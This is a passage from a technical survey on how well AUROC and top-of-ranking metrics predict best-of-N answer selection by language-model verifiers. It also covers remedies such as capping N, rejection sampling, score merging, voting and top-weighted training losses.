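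Grading errors affect metrics at the top of the ranking most when they are related to the verifier's scores. Random errors can affect AUROC more. Suppose 1% of the answers to a problem are correct (π = 0.01), and the grader passes all of them plus a random 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the answers labelled correct are then wrong. A perfect verifier still has a top-1% precision of 1, but its measured AUROC falls to about 0.75 because the mislabelled answers are scattered through the rest of the ranking.

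However, errors are probably related to the scores, because a reward model may favour a style of answer that the grading program handles badly. This may have happened when Tulu 3 scored answers without the question.

Checking labels by hand is most useful for the answers that win at the chosen N. At N = K each problem has one winner, so a benchmark of 500 problems needs only 500 checks. The checks should include winners that the program marked correct as well as those it marked wrong, because rechecking only the apparent failures can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it.

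Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the 32 responses were correct, partly because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer with nonsensical reasoning and still be labeled correct. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the hard problems on which people are most likely to use a large N.

### Averages over problems

Answers have to be ranked within each problem before top precision is averaged across problems. If they are pooled into one ranking, top precision has the same weakness as pooled AUROC. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard question, the top half of the difficulty scorer's pooled ranking is the ten answers to the easy question, so its top precision is 90%. The answer ranker's top half is the ten answers to the hard question, so its top precision is only 10%, although it is the better verifier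 for best-of-N.

Before computing AUROC for PPE, Frick and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, so a verifier can no longer gain by giving every answer to an easy question a high score. This is a partial fix, because the comparisons still include pairs from different prompts, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt gets exactly 1 whether it is right or wrong.

Even a correctly computed average can hide opposite curves. The Eurus reward model, for example, ranked Python programs well at the top for one generator and badly for another, so users of either generator would learn little from the average. The average would also change if the benchmark included more programs from one generator and fewer from another, even if the verifier stayed the same.

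Separate curves for each generator, task or difficulty level can reveal such differences. Curves for single problems are usually too noisy, because each depends on one label at N = K. Grouping problems by whether their top answer is correct creates an artificial fall, like the one suspected in Yano and colleagues' "reward hacking" subset.

A safer method is to split each problem's pool in half at random. The first half is used to assign the problem to a group, for example by base accuracy or by whether its estimated curve falls, and the second half is used to measure the curve for that group. A fall that appeared in the first half only by chance should not reappear in the second. However, splitting the pool reduces the largest N the data can support from K to K/2.

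## Do metrics of the top predict selection better than AUROC?

In the most direct comparison so far, a metric of the top of the ranking predicted selection slightly better than AUROC, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Gui and colleagues tested which metrics identify the cases where a verifier would do better with fewer than 32 candidates. Tail excess, the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers minus base accuracy, identified them with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for within-problem rank accuracy, the ordinary AUROC that tail excess was meant to improve on.

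(AUROC appears here in two roles. Rank accuracy compares correct and wrong answers to one problem. The figures 0.983 and 0.972 compare cases where a smaller N helps with cases where it doesn't.)

### Predicting where a smaller N helps

The test used the same 65 pairs of a reward model and a PPE task as the survey of downturns, with the problems split into the same halves. Gui and colleagues used one half to calculate the metrics and find the best of eight values of N, from 1 to 32, and the other half to measure how much that N gained over N = 32. They then swapped the halves, for 130 tests in all.

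A test counted as positive if the 95% interval for the gain lay entirely above zero. Only nine tests were positive, eight on the Python task MBPP+ and one on the science questions in GPQA.

| Metric | AUROC | Average precision | Rank correlation with size of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess (top 4 of 32) | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.825 (0.449 to 0.973) | 0.25 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.747 (0.337 to 0.953) | 0.26 |
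| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | 0.057 (0.026 to 0.117) | −0.11 |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.069 | 0 |

Tail excess has a higher AUROC than rank accuracy by 0.012 (interval −0.003 to 0.042) and a higher average precision by 0.079 (−0.015 to 0.215). Both intervals include zero, and rank accuracy is very slightly better at predicting the size of the gain. The third metric also uses only the top of the ranking, but it is calculated from the scores without the correctness labels, and it did no better than guessing.

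Nine positives and 121 negatives give 1,089 comparisons, so the lead in AUROC amounts to about a dozen comparisons. A single positive that dropped a dozen places in the list would account for all of it. The nine positives come from as few as five pairs of a reward model and a task, since each pair contributes two tests. Gui and colleagues got their intervals by resampling the 65 pairs, and the number of positives varies a lot between resamples. Even these wide intervals may be too narrow, because the 13 reward models all scored the same programs.

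The lead also depends on the cutoff. With the top two answers instead of the top four, tail excess has an AUROC of 0.972 and an average precision of 0.749, practically the same as rank accuracy. When the researchers used the other pairs to choose the cutoff, the result was the top two in 126 of 130 tests.

Rank accuracy did so well because most of the reward models that failed at the top also ranked answers poorly overall. Of the six that ranked the top answers badly on MBPP+, four had a rank accuracy below 0.5 and the other two were barely above it. Gui and colleagues accept that overall ranking quality can predict the problem in practice.

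### What 32 candidates can't reveal

N stopped at 32 because PPE supplies 32 responses per prompt. At that N, an error confined to the top 1% of a ranking can change selected accuracy by at most 28 points, and one confined to the top 0.1% by at most 3 points. Such errors would also be hard to detect with tail excess. Verifier 3 from the worked example passes both checks, with an AUROC of 0.98 and an excess of +42 points in its top eighth, but its accuracy drops from 93% at N = 6 to 72% at N = 32.

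The simulations contain the only clear case of a verifier that ranked answers well overall but failed as N grew. This verifier made larger errors on worse answers and had a rank accuracy of 0.83. The quality of the answers it picked improved up to N = 32, but by N = 512 it had dropped by about 0.6 on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73. A test with a pool the size of PPE's would have shown only the improvement.

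Gui and colleagues' MATH-500 experiment, with 256 answers per problem, allows a rough comparison at larger N. Two reward models each scored the answers in four input formats, giving eight curves. The lower the top-1% excess, the larger the curve's fall from its peak to N = 256, without exception. Rank accuracy gives the same order apart from one swap. But only one of the falls was statistically supported, and the comparison is biased towards top-1% excess. The top 1% of 256 answers is two or three answers, including the winner at N = 256, so the metric and the outcome partly measure the same thing.

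Without the question, the Tulu 3 reward model had a rank accuracy of 0.57 on GSM8K and 0.58 on MATH-500, but its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on GSM8K, compared with 6.0 on MATH-500. A low AUROC is therefore a reason to check the top of a ranking, but it doesn't prove that the top is bad.

### Reward-model benchmarks

People usually want to know which of several verifiers to use, and benchmarks for reward models are meant to predict that. The evidence from PPE is older and less direct than it looks. In 2024, Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to label training data for the same language model. For each of 8,000 prompts, they paired the response that the reward model scored highest out of 16 with another drawn at random. They then trained the language model to prefer the highest-scoring responses, using direct preference optimization, and collected 12,190 votes from people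 comparing the resulting models.

AUROC and pairwise accuracy predicted the human ranking better than the maximum and final scores of the best-of-32 curves did. This favours AUROC, but the outcome was people's preference for a retrained model, not the correctness of a selected answer. Frick and colleagues suggest that the best-of-N scores may matter more for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimization. They report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, but with only nine models, the 95% interval for such a figure runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

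Their published scores allow a more relevant comparison because they include AUROC and best-of-N results for 14 scorers, including the crude one based on verbosity. Ranking the 14 by average AUROC and by average accuracy at N = 32 gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation falls to 0.80 among the eight scorers with the highest AUROC, so AUROC is more useful for ruling out bad verifiers than for choosing between good ones. AUROC is also less reliable for a single generator. On responses from Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation is 0.89, and one Skywork model ranks 11th by AUROC but 5th by accuracy at N = 32.

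*RewardBench 2* tests more directly whether a benchmark predicts best-of-N performance. In most of its categories, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so the score resembles the one-against-many version of AUROC with three wrong answers. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' results at choosing among 16 responses on seven other benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and the coding tasks in HumanEval+.

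It doesn't follow that one-against-three is a better format than pairs. For 17 of the reward models, the paper lists best-of-16 results next to scores on several benchmarks, from which one can calculate these correlations:

| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the three weakest |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (pairs) | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 (one correct, three wrong) | 0.91 | 0.65 |
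| RM-Bench (pairs) | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, correctness tasks | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The first column is high for every benchmark because the researchers deliberately trained some bad models on reversed preferences, which are easy to detect with any sensible test. Among the other 14 models, RewardBench 2 is a better predictor than the original RewardBench but a worse one than RM-Bench, which, like the original, uses pairs. A benchmark's content seems to matter more than its scoring method. PPE has an advantage here because it includes MATH and instruction following, which are also among the best-of-16 tasks. Within RewardBench 2, the mathematics category was an especially good predictor for mathematics and code.

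All these best-of-16 results come from a fairly weak generator, an early training stage of Tulu 3 8B. The researchers had also tried stronger generators, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made too little difference, and results on one task no longer correlated with results on another. A high correlation therefore requires problems where the choice of response affects the score.

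Later work has kept N small. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares benchmark rankings with best-of-16 results for 20 reward models, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses RewardBench 2, with 4 responses, and PPE, with 32. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, and its results depend heavily on how agreement is measured. Its ranking of reward models scored 0.92 against their best-of-N ranking on NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of a list, but the rank correlation was only 0.26. The reported correlations are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be with six reward models, so neither figure is precise. Questions of taste have no correct answers, so the result may not carry over to mathematics or code.

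### Choosing an anomaly detector by AUROC

Unlike the studies above, Škvára and colleagues measured what a user loses by choosing with the wrong metric. They studied anomaly detectors, which are programs that rank items by how unusual they look. They converted 36 public datasets into 172 detection problems and ran four standard detectors with various settings. For each problem they picked the detector and settings with the best AUROC, then checked how far these fell short of the best available on the metric a user would care about. They repeated this with other metrics in place of AUROC.

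The table gives the average shortfall as a share of the best possible value. The first figure in each cell is for clean training data, and the second is for training data with about 5% anomalies.

| Metric used to choose | True positive rate at F = 0.05 | True positive rate at F = 0.01 | Precision in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.0% / 1.9% | 2.4% / 5.2% | 2.3% / 5.1% |
| Partial AUROC up to F = 0.05 | 0.4% / 0.9% | 0.9% / 1.1% | 1.8% / 1.8% |
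| True positive rate at F = 0.05 | none | 4.5% / 4.6% | 4.6% / 4.6% |

Choosing by AUROC led to a greater loss in performance the more the user cared about the top of the ranking, and the loss was greater still when the training data were contaminated. Partial AUROC up to a false positive rate of 0.05 reduced the loss in every column, even for users who cared about a rate of 0.01. But with clean data, the true positive rate at 0.05, also a metric of the top, predicted performance at 0.01 less well than AUROC did. A single point on the curve is noisy, and this one was measured at a different false positive rate from the one the user cared about.

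The losses were modest, and the average ranking of the four detectors hardly depended on the metric. Nearest neighbours came first by AUROC and by most of the alternatives. Škvára and colleagues infer that ROC curves with a good area that are useless at low false-positive rates are probably rare in practice, though they don't rule them out.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to verifiers. First, the researchers chose and evaluated detectors on the same test data, to separate the effect of the metric from other noise. When a partial AUROC and a true positive rate depend on the same few high-scoring items, the same chance variation affects both, so the advantage of partial AUROC would probably be smaller on new data. Second, a security analyst who reviews the top 1% of alerts can tolerate a few false ones at the very top, whereas best-of-N returns only the first answer.

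### When the two kinds of metric should part

AUROC and selected accuracy can rank two verifiers differently only if the verifiers' ROC curves cross. In the ROC formula for selected accuracy, raising the curve at any point lowers the chance of failure at every N. So a verifier whose curve is never below another's has at least as high an AUROC and at least as high a selected accuracy, whatever N and π are.

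If verifiers' scores are Gaussian with the same spread for correct and wrong answers, their ROC curves never cross. The gap between the means, measured in units of the spread, determines the whole curve, and AUROC determines that gap. AUROC is therefore sufficient for verifiers of this kind, and it is a steadier estimate than metrics of the top because it uses every pair of correct and wrong answers. This is a derivation, and real verifiers meet the equal-spread condition only roughly. Most of the reward models that Yano and colleagues measured had a larger spread of scores for wrong answers than for correct ones.

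Small N also favours agreement, but in theory not for long. With π = 0.5, the two crude verifiers from the three-candidate example, both with an AUROC of 0.8, have these selected accuracies:

| N | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of correct answers at the bottom | 65.0% | 78.5% | 92.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 20% of wrong answers at the top | 65.0% | 66.5% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 3.4% |

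The PPE scores show nothing like this at N = 32. The close agreement there is due to the particular reward models, not to N being small.

The best real example of a disagreement at larger N is still the pair of Qwen3 graders that tied on GSM8K at small N and then separated. Dorner and colleagues didn't test whether a metric of the top, measured on one set of problems, predicts the winner on another.

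Low base accuracy should widen the gap between the two kinds of metric, because a larger N is needed to get a correct candidate. Suppose a verifier ranks one wrong answer in 300 above every correct one, which lowers its AUROC by at most 0.003. On a problem with π = 0.5, five candidates give a 97% chance of including a correct one, and fewer than 1% of such sets include an overrated answer. With π = 0.01, it takes about 350 candidates to have the same chance of including a correct one, and 68% of those sets include an overrated answer, so the verifier picks a wrong answer.

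No experiment has tested that calculation yet. Gui and colleagues' comparison uses at most 32 candidates, and its problems are mainly of moderate difficulty because PPE leaves out most prompts with fewer than 10% correct responses. AUROC should predict selection best under these conditions.

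## What can be done when the top of the ranking is unreliable?

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. Verifier 3 from the worked example picks a correct answer 37% of the time at N = 100 but 93% of the time at N = 6. Someone who knew its ranking could choose N = 6, recover most of the loss and draw 94 fewer candidates per problem. In practice nobody knows the ranking exactly, so N has to be chosen using labelled data or the scores themselves.

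### Drawing fewer candidates

Gui and colleagues tested a cap on N using the same 65 pairs of a reward model and a PPE task, and the same halves of the problems, as before. If the four highest-scoring responses out of 32 were correct less often than average on one half, they chose the best N on that half and used it on the other. Otherwise, they kept N = 32.

The cap raised accuracy over best-of-32 by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 pairs (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). On the six pairs with a bad top, it raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points (5.2 to 13.8). Those six gains account for practically all of the overall improvement, so the cap made practically no difference to the other 59 pairs.

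Most of the combined gain (82%) came from the four of six pairs for which the best N was 1. Setting N to 1 means returning a random candidate and ignoring the verifier.

Setting the cap takes about 8,000 correctness labels per task (32 for each of roughly 250 problems), which are easy to get if a program checks the answers. The cap can be estimated precisely only if accuracy has a sharp peak as N grows. When the Tulu 3 reward model scored MATH-500 answers without seeing the question, accuracy clearly fell after the peak, and all the estimates of the best N were 3 or 4. With the question included, the curve was nearly flat, and the estimates ranged from 6 to 68 depending on how the researchers smoothed the data. On a flat curve, a wrong cap has little effect on accuracy, but it can waste many candidates.

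Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. For each problem, the rule fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the candidates' scores as they arrive. The researchers assume that the Gaussian with the higher mean describes the correct answers and the other describes the wrong ones. If the lower Gaussian has the larger spread, the rule calculates the Gaussian crossover, the number of candidates N at which the highest wrong score should reach the highest correct one. Sampling stops after that many candidates, but never before the 32nd, because the approximation is poor for small N.

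They tested it on the stored pools of 10,000 candidates. With a budget of 8,192 candidates per problem, the results over all problems were:

| Reward model | Accuracy without stopping | Accuracy with stopping | Candidates saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 28% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 28% |
| AllenAI RB2, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32% |

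The rule saved a fifth to a third of the candidates and left accuracy about the same, with a small gain for the AllenAI model. At some smaller budgets it stopped too early. The largest loss was 0.4 points, for the 8B Skywork model with a budget of 1,024.

The gains look bigger on the "reward hacking" subset, where the smallest Skywork model went from 3.7% to 7.9%. But the subset's curve suggests that it consists of problems whose highest-scoring stored candidate is wrong. If so, any rule that draws fewer candidates will do better there, because it is less likely to draw the wrong top-scoring one.

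The rule can fail if wrong answers have the higher mean score, because it then takes them for the correct ones. Yano and colleagues found a higher mean for wrong answers in 11% of problem instances, which fall into two groups:

- In 1.4% of instances, the correct answers have the lower mean but the larger spread. Accuracy should fall at first and recover at large N, but the rule stops before the recovery.
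- In the other 9.7%, the wrong answers have the higher mean and at least as large a spread, so accuracy should fall from the start. The best choice would be a single candidate, but the rule never stops.

They suggest stopping only if the two means differ by at least 1. This reduces the first group to 0.4% of instances and the share of instances where stopping should help from 71% to 57%. A difference of 1 doesn't mean the same for every reward model, though, since the measured spreads ranged from about 0.6 to 8.6.

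Those percentages are calculated from the true means of correct and wrong answers, which aren't available to the rule. On a hard problem, the candidates may not include a correct answer. If π = 0.01, the first 32 candidates include none 72% of the time, and the two curves then describe two kinds of wrong answer.

### Spreading the choice below the top

Soft best-of-N picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the score. With λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and with a very large λ the method is ordinary best-of-N.

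Khalaf and colleagues add a method, Best-of-Poisson, that randomises N instead. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-N with that many candidates. The method is meant to raise the average score while staying close to the generator's usual output. For a given average score, it comes within 0.007 of the smallest possible KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For right-or-wrong answers it has no advantage over a cap, because its accuracy is an average of best-of-N accuracies at different values of N and so can't exceed the accuracy at the best single N.

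Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses N, λ or μ from labelled data. It converts scores into positions in the ranking and finds the setting at which a small increase would neither help nor hurt. For best-of-N this means solving

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

For Verifier 3 the solution is 6.06, which rounds to the correct answer of 6.

The method relies on a theorem that can't hold in general, which says that accuracy has at most one turning point as the setting increases, whatever the true reward. In the earlier example with two kinds of problem, average accuracy rises, falls and then rises again. The equation then has two solutions, and one of them is close to the worst N instead of the best. With a labelled pool, it is safer to calculate accuracy at every N and choose the N with the highest accuracy.

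Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on 60,000 responses to one prompt, reversing the relation between score and quality in the top few percent. When they reversed the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave 10% higher average quality than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. They then trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the truth. In the runs where quality eventually fell, tuning any of the three settings recovered the peak. Neither test used answers that a program could check.

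Gui and colleagues tested soft selection on checkable answers, using ranks instead of scores and choosing λ on half of the problems. On the six bad pairs it gained 9.16 points, close to the cap's 9.24. Over all 65 pairs it gained 0.68, which implies an average loss of about 0.2 points on the other 59. The likely reason is that soft selection passed over the top-ranked response about one time in eight, even at the largest λ they allowed. It also uses all 32 candidates every time, whereas a cap uses fewer.

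In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose a more cautious rule, InferenceTimePessimism. It gives a candidate zero weight if its score is below a cut-off, and above the cut-off the weight rises linearly with the score, so an extreme score counts for much less than under the exponential weights of soft best-of-N. They designed the rule so that its guaranteed performance doesn't get worse as N grows.

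For each problem, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. This needs no labels, but the scores alone can't show whether a heavy tail comes from the wrong answers. Gui and colleagues could not compare either method with their cap, because the public data lack the generator probabilities and normalised rewards that they say the methods require.

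### Accepting any answer above a threshold

Every rule so far is more likely to return a candidate the higher it ranks. Any such rule is equivalent to choosing a fraction x at random from some distribution, then picking at random from the top x of the ranking. Its accuracy on a single problem is therefore an average of top precisions at different values of x, so it can't be higher than the best of them. For Verifier 3, the best top precision is 98%, at x = 51%, because the top 51% contains all the correct answers and the bad 1%.

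Rejection sampling, which returns the first candidate to pass a threshold, reaches that maximum because its accuracy is the precision at the threshold. The average number of candidates is one divided by the share that the threshold accepts:

cost = 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

For Verifier 3 with π = 0.5, the best that each rule can do is:

| Rule | Best setting | Selected accuracy | Candidates drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
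| Best-of-100 | none | 37% | 100 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 6.5 | 91% | 7.5 on average |
| Soft best-of-N, using ranks | λ = 7.9 | about 91% | 100 |
| Best-of-N with a cap | N = 6 | 93% | 6 |
| Straight-line weights, using ranks | cut-off at u = 0.48 | about 96% | 100 |
| Rejection sampling | accept the top 51% | 98% | 2 on average |

The settings assume that someone knows the ranking exactly. Rejection sampling does best partly because it stops as soon as it has an acceptable answer, and the same is true with the other two verifiers. Accepting only the top 30% under Verifier 1 gives 100% accuracy with an average of 3.3 candidates, and accepting the top 33% under Verifier 2 gives 97% with an average of 3.1. Best-of-3 gives about 75% with either verifier.

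Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage. If the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N when both draw the same number of candidates on average. The rank formula explains why. To draw N candidates on average, a threshold must accept 1/N of them, so the returned answer's position is uniform over the top 1/N of the ranking, with density N there and zero below. The position of the best-of-N winner has density N·u^(N−1), which is never higher than N, so some of its probability must lie below the top 1/N. If accuracy never falls towards the top, those lower positions can't be more accurate.

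The difference between rejection sampling and best-of-N is largest for small N. With a perfect verifier and π = 0.5, rejection sampling reaches 100% accuracy with an average of two draws, compared with 75% for best-of-2.

When the top of the ranking is unreliable, a threshold that is too strict does worse than best-of-n. Under Verifier 3, a threshold that accepts only the top 1% draws 100 candidates on average and always returns a wrong answer, while best-of-100 is right 37% of the time. Setting the threshold therefore requires labelled data, just as choosing a cap does.

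Dorner and colleagues also compared the methods on all of MATH500 and the GSM8K test set, using the 4B and 32B Qwen3 graders. They stopped rejection sampling after 25 candidates and counted the problem as wrong if none had passed. Rejection sampling did better when both methods used few candidates, and the two performed equally well when they used more. On one GSM8K question, rejection sampling stayed ahead even though the grader's ROC curve was not fully concave.

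In practice, the main difficulty with a threshold is that it compares scores across problems, while best-of-N compares them only within a problem. If a verifier gives lower scores to every answer on hard problems, a single threshold may accept almost every answer on easy problems and none on hard ones. Rescaling the scores differently for each problem doesn't affect which answer best-of-N picks, but it can change which answers pass the threshold. The best threshold also varies with π, even if the ROC curve does not.

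Rejection sampling is also slow, because each draw has to wait for the verdict on the previous one. The number of candidates needed varies widely between runs. With an acceptance rate of 1%, the average is 100, but one run in twenty needs about 300 or more. Drawing candidates in batches would reduce the waiting but leave some of them unused.

According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), how far any sampling method falls short of the best possible policy depends on both the generator's coverage and the ROC curve.

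### Merging the top scores

Best-of-N can get much of the same benefit if it treats all scores above some level as equal and breaks the tie at random. If the top 51% of Verifier 3's ranking forms one tied group, 50 out of every 51 candidates in it are correct. Selected accuracy becomes

(50/51) · (1 − 0.49^N),

which rises to 98% by N = 10 and stays there. At N = 100, that is an improvement from 37% to 98%, although AUROC rises only from 0.98 to 0.99.

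The size of the merged group matters:

| Share of the ranking merged | Selected accuracy at N = 100 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 51% | 98% |
| 60% | 83% |

If the top 1% of the ranking consists of wrong answers, giving only those answers the same score changes nothing, because any pick among them is still wrong. Tying a larger group adds correct answers and improves the chance of picking one, but extending the group too far also brings in the wrong answers further down the ranking.

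Isotonic regression is a standard way to find the right groups from labelled data. It works up the ranking and merges neighbouring groups whenever the upper one has the lower accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy never falls from one group to the next one up, so selected accuracy can't fall as N grows. On the ROC plot, this replaces every dent in the curve with a straight line. The new curve is nowhere below the old one, so merging never lowers selected accuracy, whatever the value of N. With Verifier 3 at N = 6, for example, it raises accuracy from 93% to 97%.

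Moving the bad 1% to the bottom of the ranking would do even better, with nearly 100% accuracy at N = 100, but it is riskier. If the 1% looks bad only because of a labelling error, or is not bad on new problems, this change would put the best answers last. Merging would only stop the verifier from ranking them above the rest of the group.

Both changes need correctness labels for high-scoring candidates. Fitting a map from old scores to new ones exactly to a single problem would require labelled answers to that problem, and anyone with those labels could return a correct answer without a verifier. The map therefore has to be fitted on other problems, where correctness may vary with score in a different way.

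An extreme case shows what can go wrong. Suppose half the problems look like Verifier 3's, and on the other half only the top 1% of candidates are correct. Averaged over both halves, accuracy by rank is 50% in the top 1% and also 50% in the next half of the ranking. The average shows no inversion, even though half the problems have one. Merging the top 51% everywhere gives this at N = 100:

| | Before merging | After merging |
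|---|---|---|
| Problems with a bad top | 37% | 98% |
| Problems where only the top is good | 63% | 2% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Real reward models show a similar conflict between generators. The Eurus model ranked Claude 3 Haiku's programs badly at the top, and a map learned from those programs would make Eurus rank good and mediocre programs by Llama 3 8B equally. The gain of 61 points was calculated for an idealised verifier, and its size on real ones is unknown because neither Gui and colleagues nor Yano and colleagues tried merging on their reward models.

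### Letting the top answers vote

A vote among the highest-scoring candidates can be more accurate than any random pick from the top of the ranking, because it uses agreement between candidates, which the scores don't capture.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues let only the highest-scoring solutions vote on the final answer, using the GSM8K verifier whose accuracy fell when it chose from more than 400 solutions. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200.

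Five voters are enough to recover most of the accuracy lost under Verifier 3 at N = 100. On average, one of the 100 candidates comes from the bad 1%. The vote can go wrong only if at least three candidates come from that group, which happens 8% of the time. Accuracy is therefore at least 92% even if all the wrong answers are the same, and about 98% if they are all different.

But the number of voters has to grow with N. Among 3,200 candidates, about 32 come from the bad 1%, and they would take nearly all of 30 voting places. Cobbe and colleagues got their best results with 30 voters, so any unreliable section at the top of their verifier's ranking was probably well below 1% of the candidates. That fits with performance declining only after 400 solutions.

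Voting also has limits of its own:

- It needs answers that a program can compare. Numbers are easy, and programs can vote through their outputs on shared inputs, as in the method of Ma and colleagues. Two correct proofs rarely look alike.
- It fails if the high-scoring wrong answers share a mistake. A verifier that overrates one particular error will fill the top places with solutions that contain it, and they will all agree.
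- It can discard a rare correct answer. On the AIME problem where Zhao and colleagues' repeated checks picked out the one correct solution among 200, two agreeing wrong answers among the other voters would have outvoted it.

Voting protects against a few overrated answers but doesn't make the verifier better at finding correct ones. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, voting levelled off as early as picking the highest-scoring answer did.

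### Training for the top

The remaining option is to train a verifier that makes fewer mistakes at the top. Work on this began well before language models. Rudin's *The P-Norm Push* (2009) gives each wrong item a penalty, which is the share of correct items it outranks, raised to a power p. (Training uses a smooth version of this count.) With p = 1, the average penalty is one minus AUROC. A larger p makes the penalty depend mainly on the wrong items that rank highest. For the three verifiers, the average penalties are:

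| p | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Verifier 3 has the lowest penalty at p = 1 and p = 2. Verifier 1 has the lowest penalty from p = 3 onwards, which is consistent with its better selection at large N.

The failure rate of best-of-N has almost the same form. A wrong candidate wins if it outranks the other N − 1, so the failure rate is proportional to the average, over wrong answers, of

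(share of all candidates that it outranks)^(N−1).

So p corresponds to N − 1, and the share covers all candidates instead of only the correct ones. One could train directly on a smooth version of this expression. But at large N, nearly all of the penalty comes from a few answers per problem, so the training signal is noisy and depends heavily on whether their labels are right.

*Accuracy at the Top* (Boyd, Cortes and colleagues, 2012) trains a scorer to put correct items above a cutoff, set at a chosen quantile of the scores, and wrong ones below it. This is hard to optimise because the cutoff depends on the scorer, so the paper splits the problem into simpler ones by trying each training item as the boundary. For best-of-N, the runner-up rule suggests a cutoff between the top 1/N and the top 2/N.

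In *Bipartite Ranking* (2016), Menon and Williamson study the p-norm push together with ordinary losses for estimating probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both kinds of loss rank items by their probability of being correct, which is the best ranking at every N. Losses that weight the top can therefore help only when a model has to compromise, for instance because it is small or has few training examples. Menon and Williamson also designed new losses for the top of a list, which performed about as well as the p-norm push.

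Few researchers have tested these losses on language-model verifiers. In 2025, Dorner and colleagues still listed training verifiers for a particular number of candidates as future work.

Changing the training data may matter more than changing the loss. Random samples contain few of the answers that decide best-of-N at large N. If the flaw lies in the top 0.1% of the ranking, only one random label in a thousand falls there. A search finds such answers much faster:

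1. Train a verifier in the usual way.
2. Draw 1,000 candidates for each training problem and score them all.
3. Label the winner for each problem, and add it to the training set.
4. Retrain and repeat.

The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates comes from the top 0.1% of the ranking 63% of the time. Labelling this winner for each of 1,000 problems therefore gives about 630 labels from that region, whereas labelling 1,000 random candidates would give about one. This method needs fewer labels but more generation, with a million candidates per round. Several rounds are probably necessary, because retraining changes the ranking and other wrong answers may rise to the top. *SWE-ABS* used the same idea to strengthen unit tests.

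Training the generator against an unreliable verifier doesn't avoid the problem. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning that rewards any answer above a score threshold, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best trained generator produces the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling at that threshold. Its accuracy then equals the verifier's precision at the threshold, so if most answers above the threshold are wrong, most of the trained generator's answers will be wrong.
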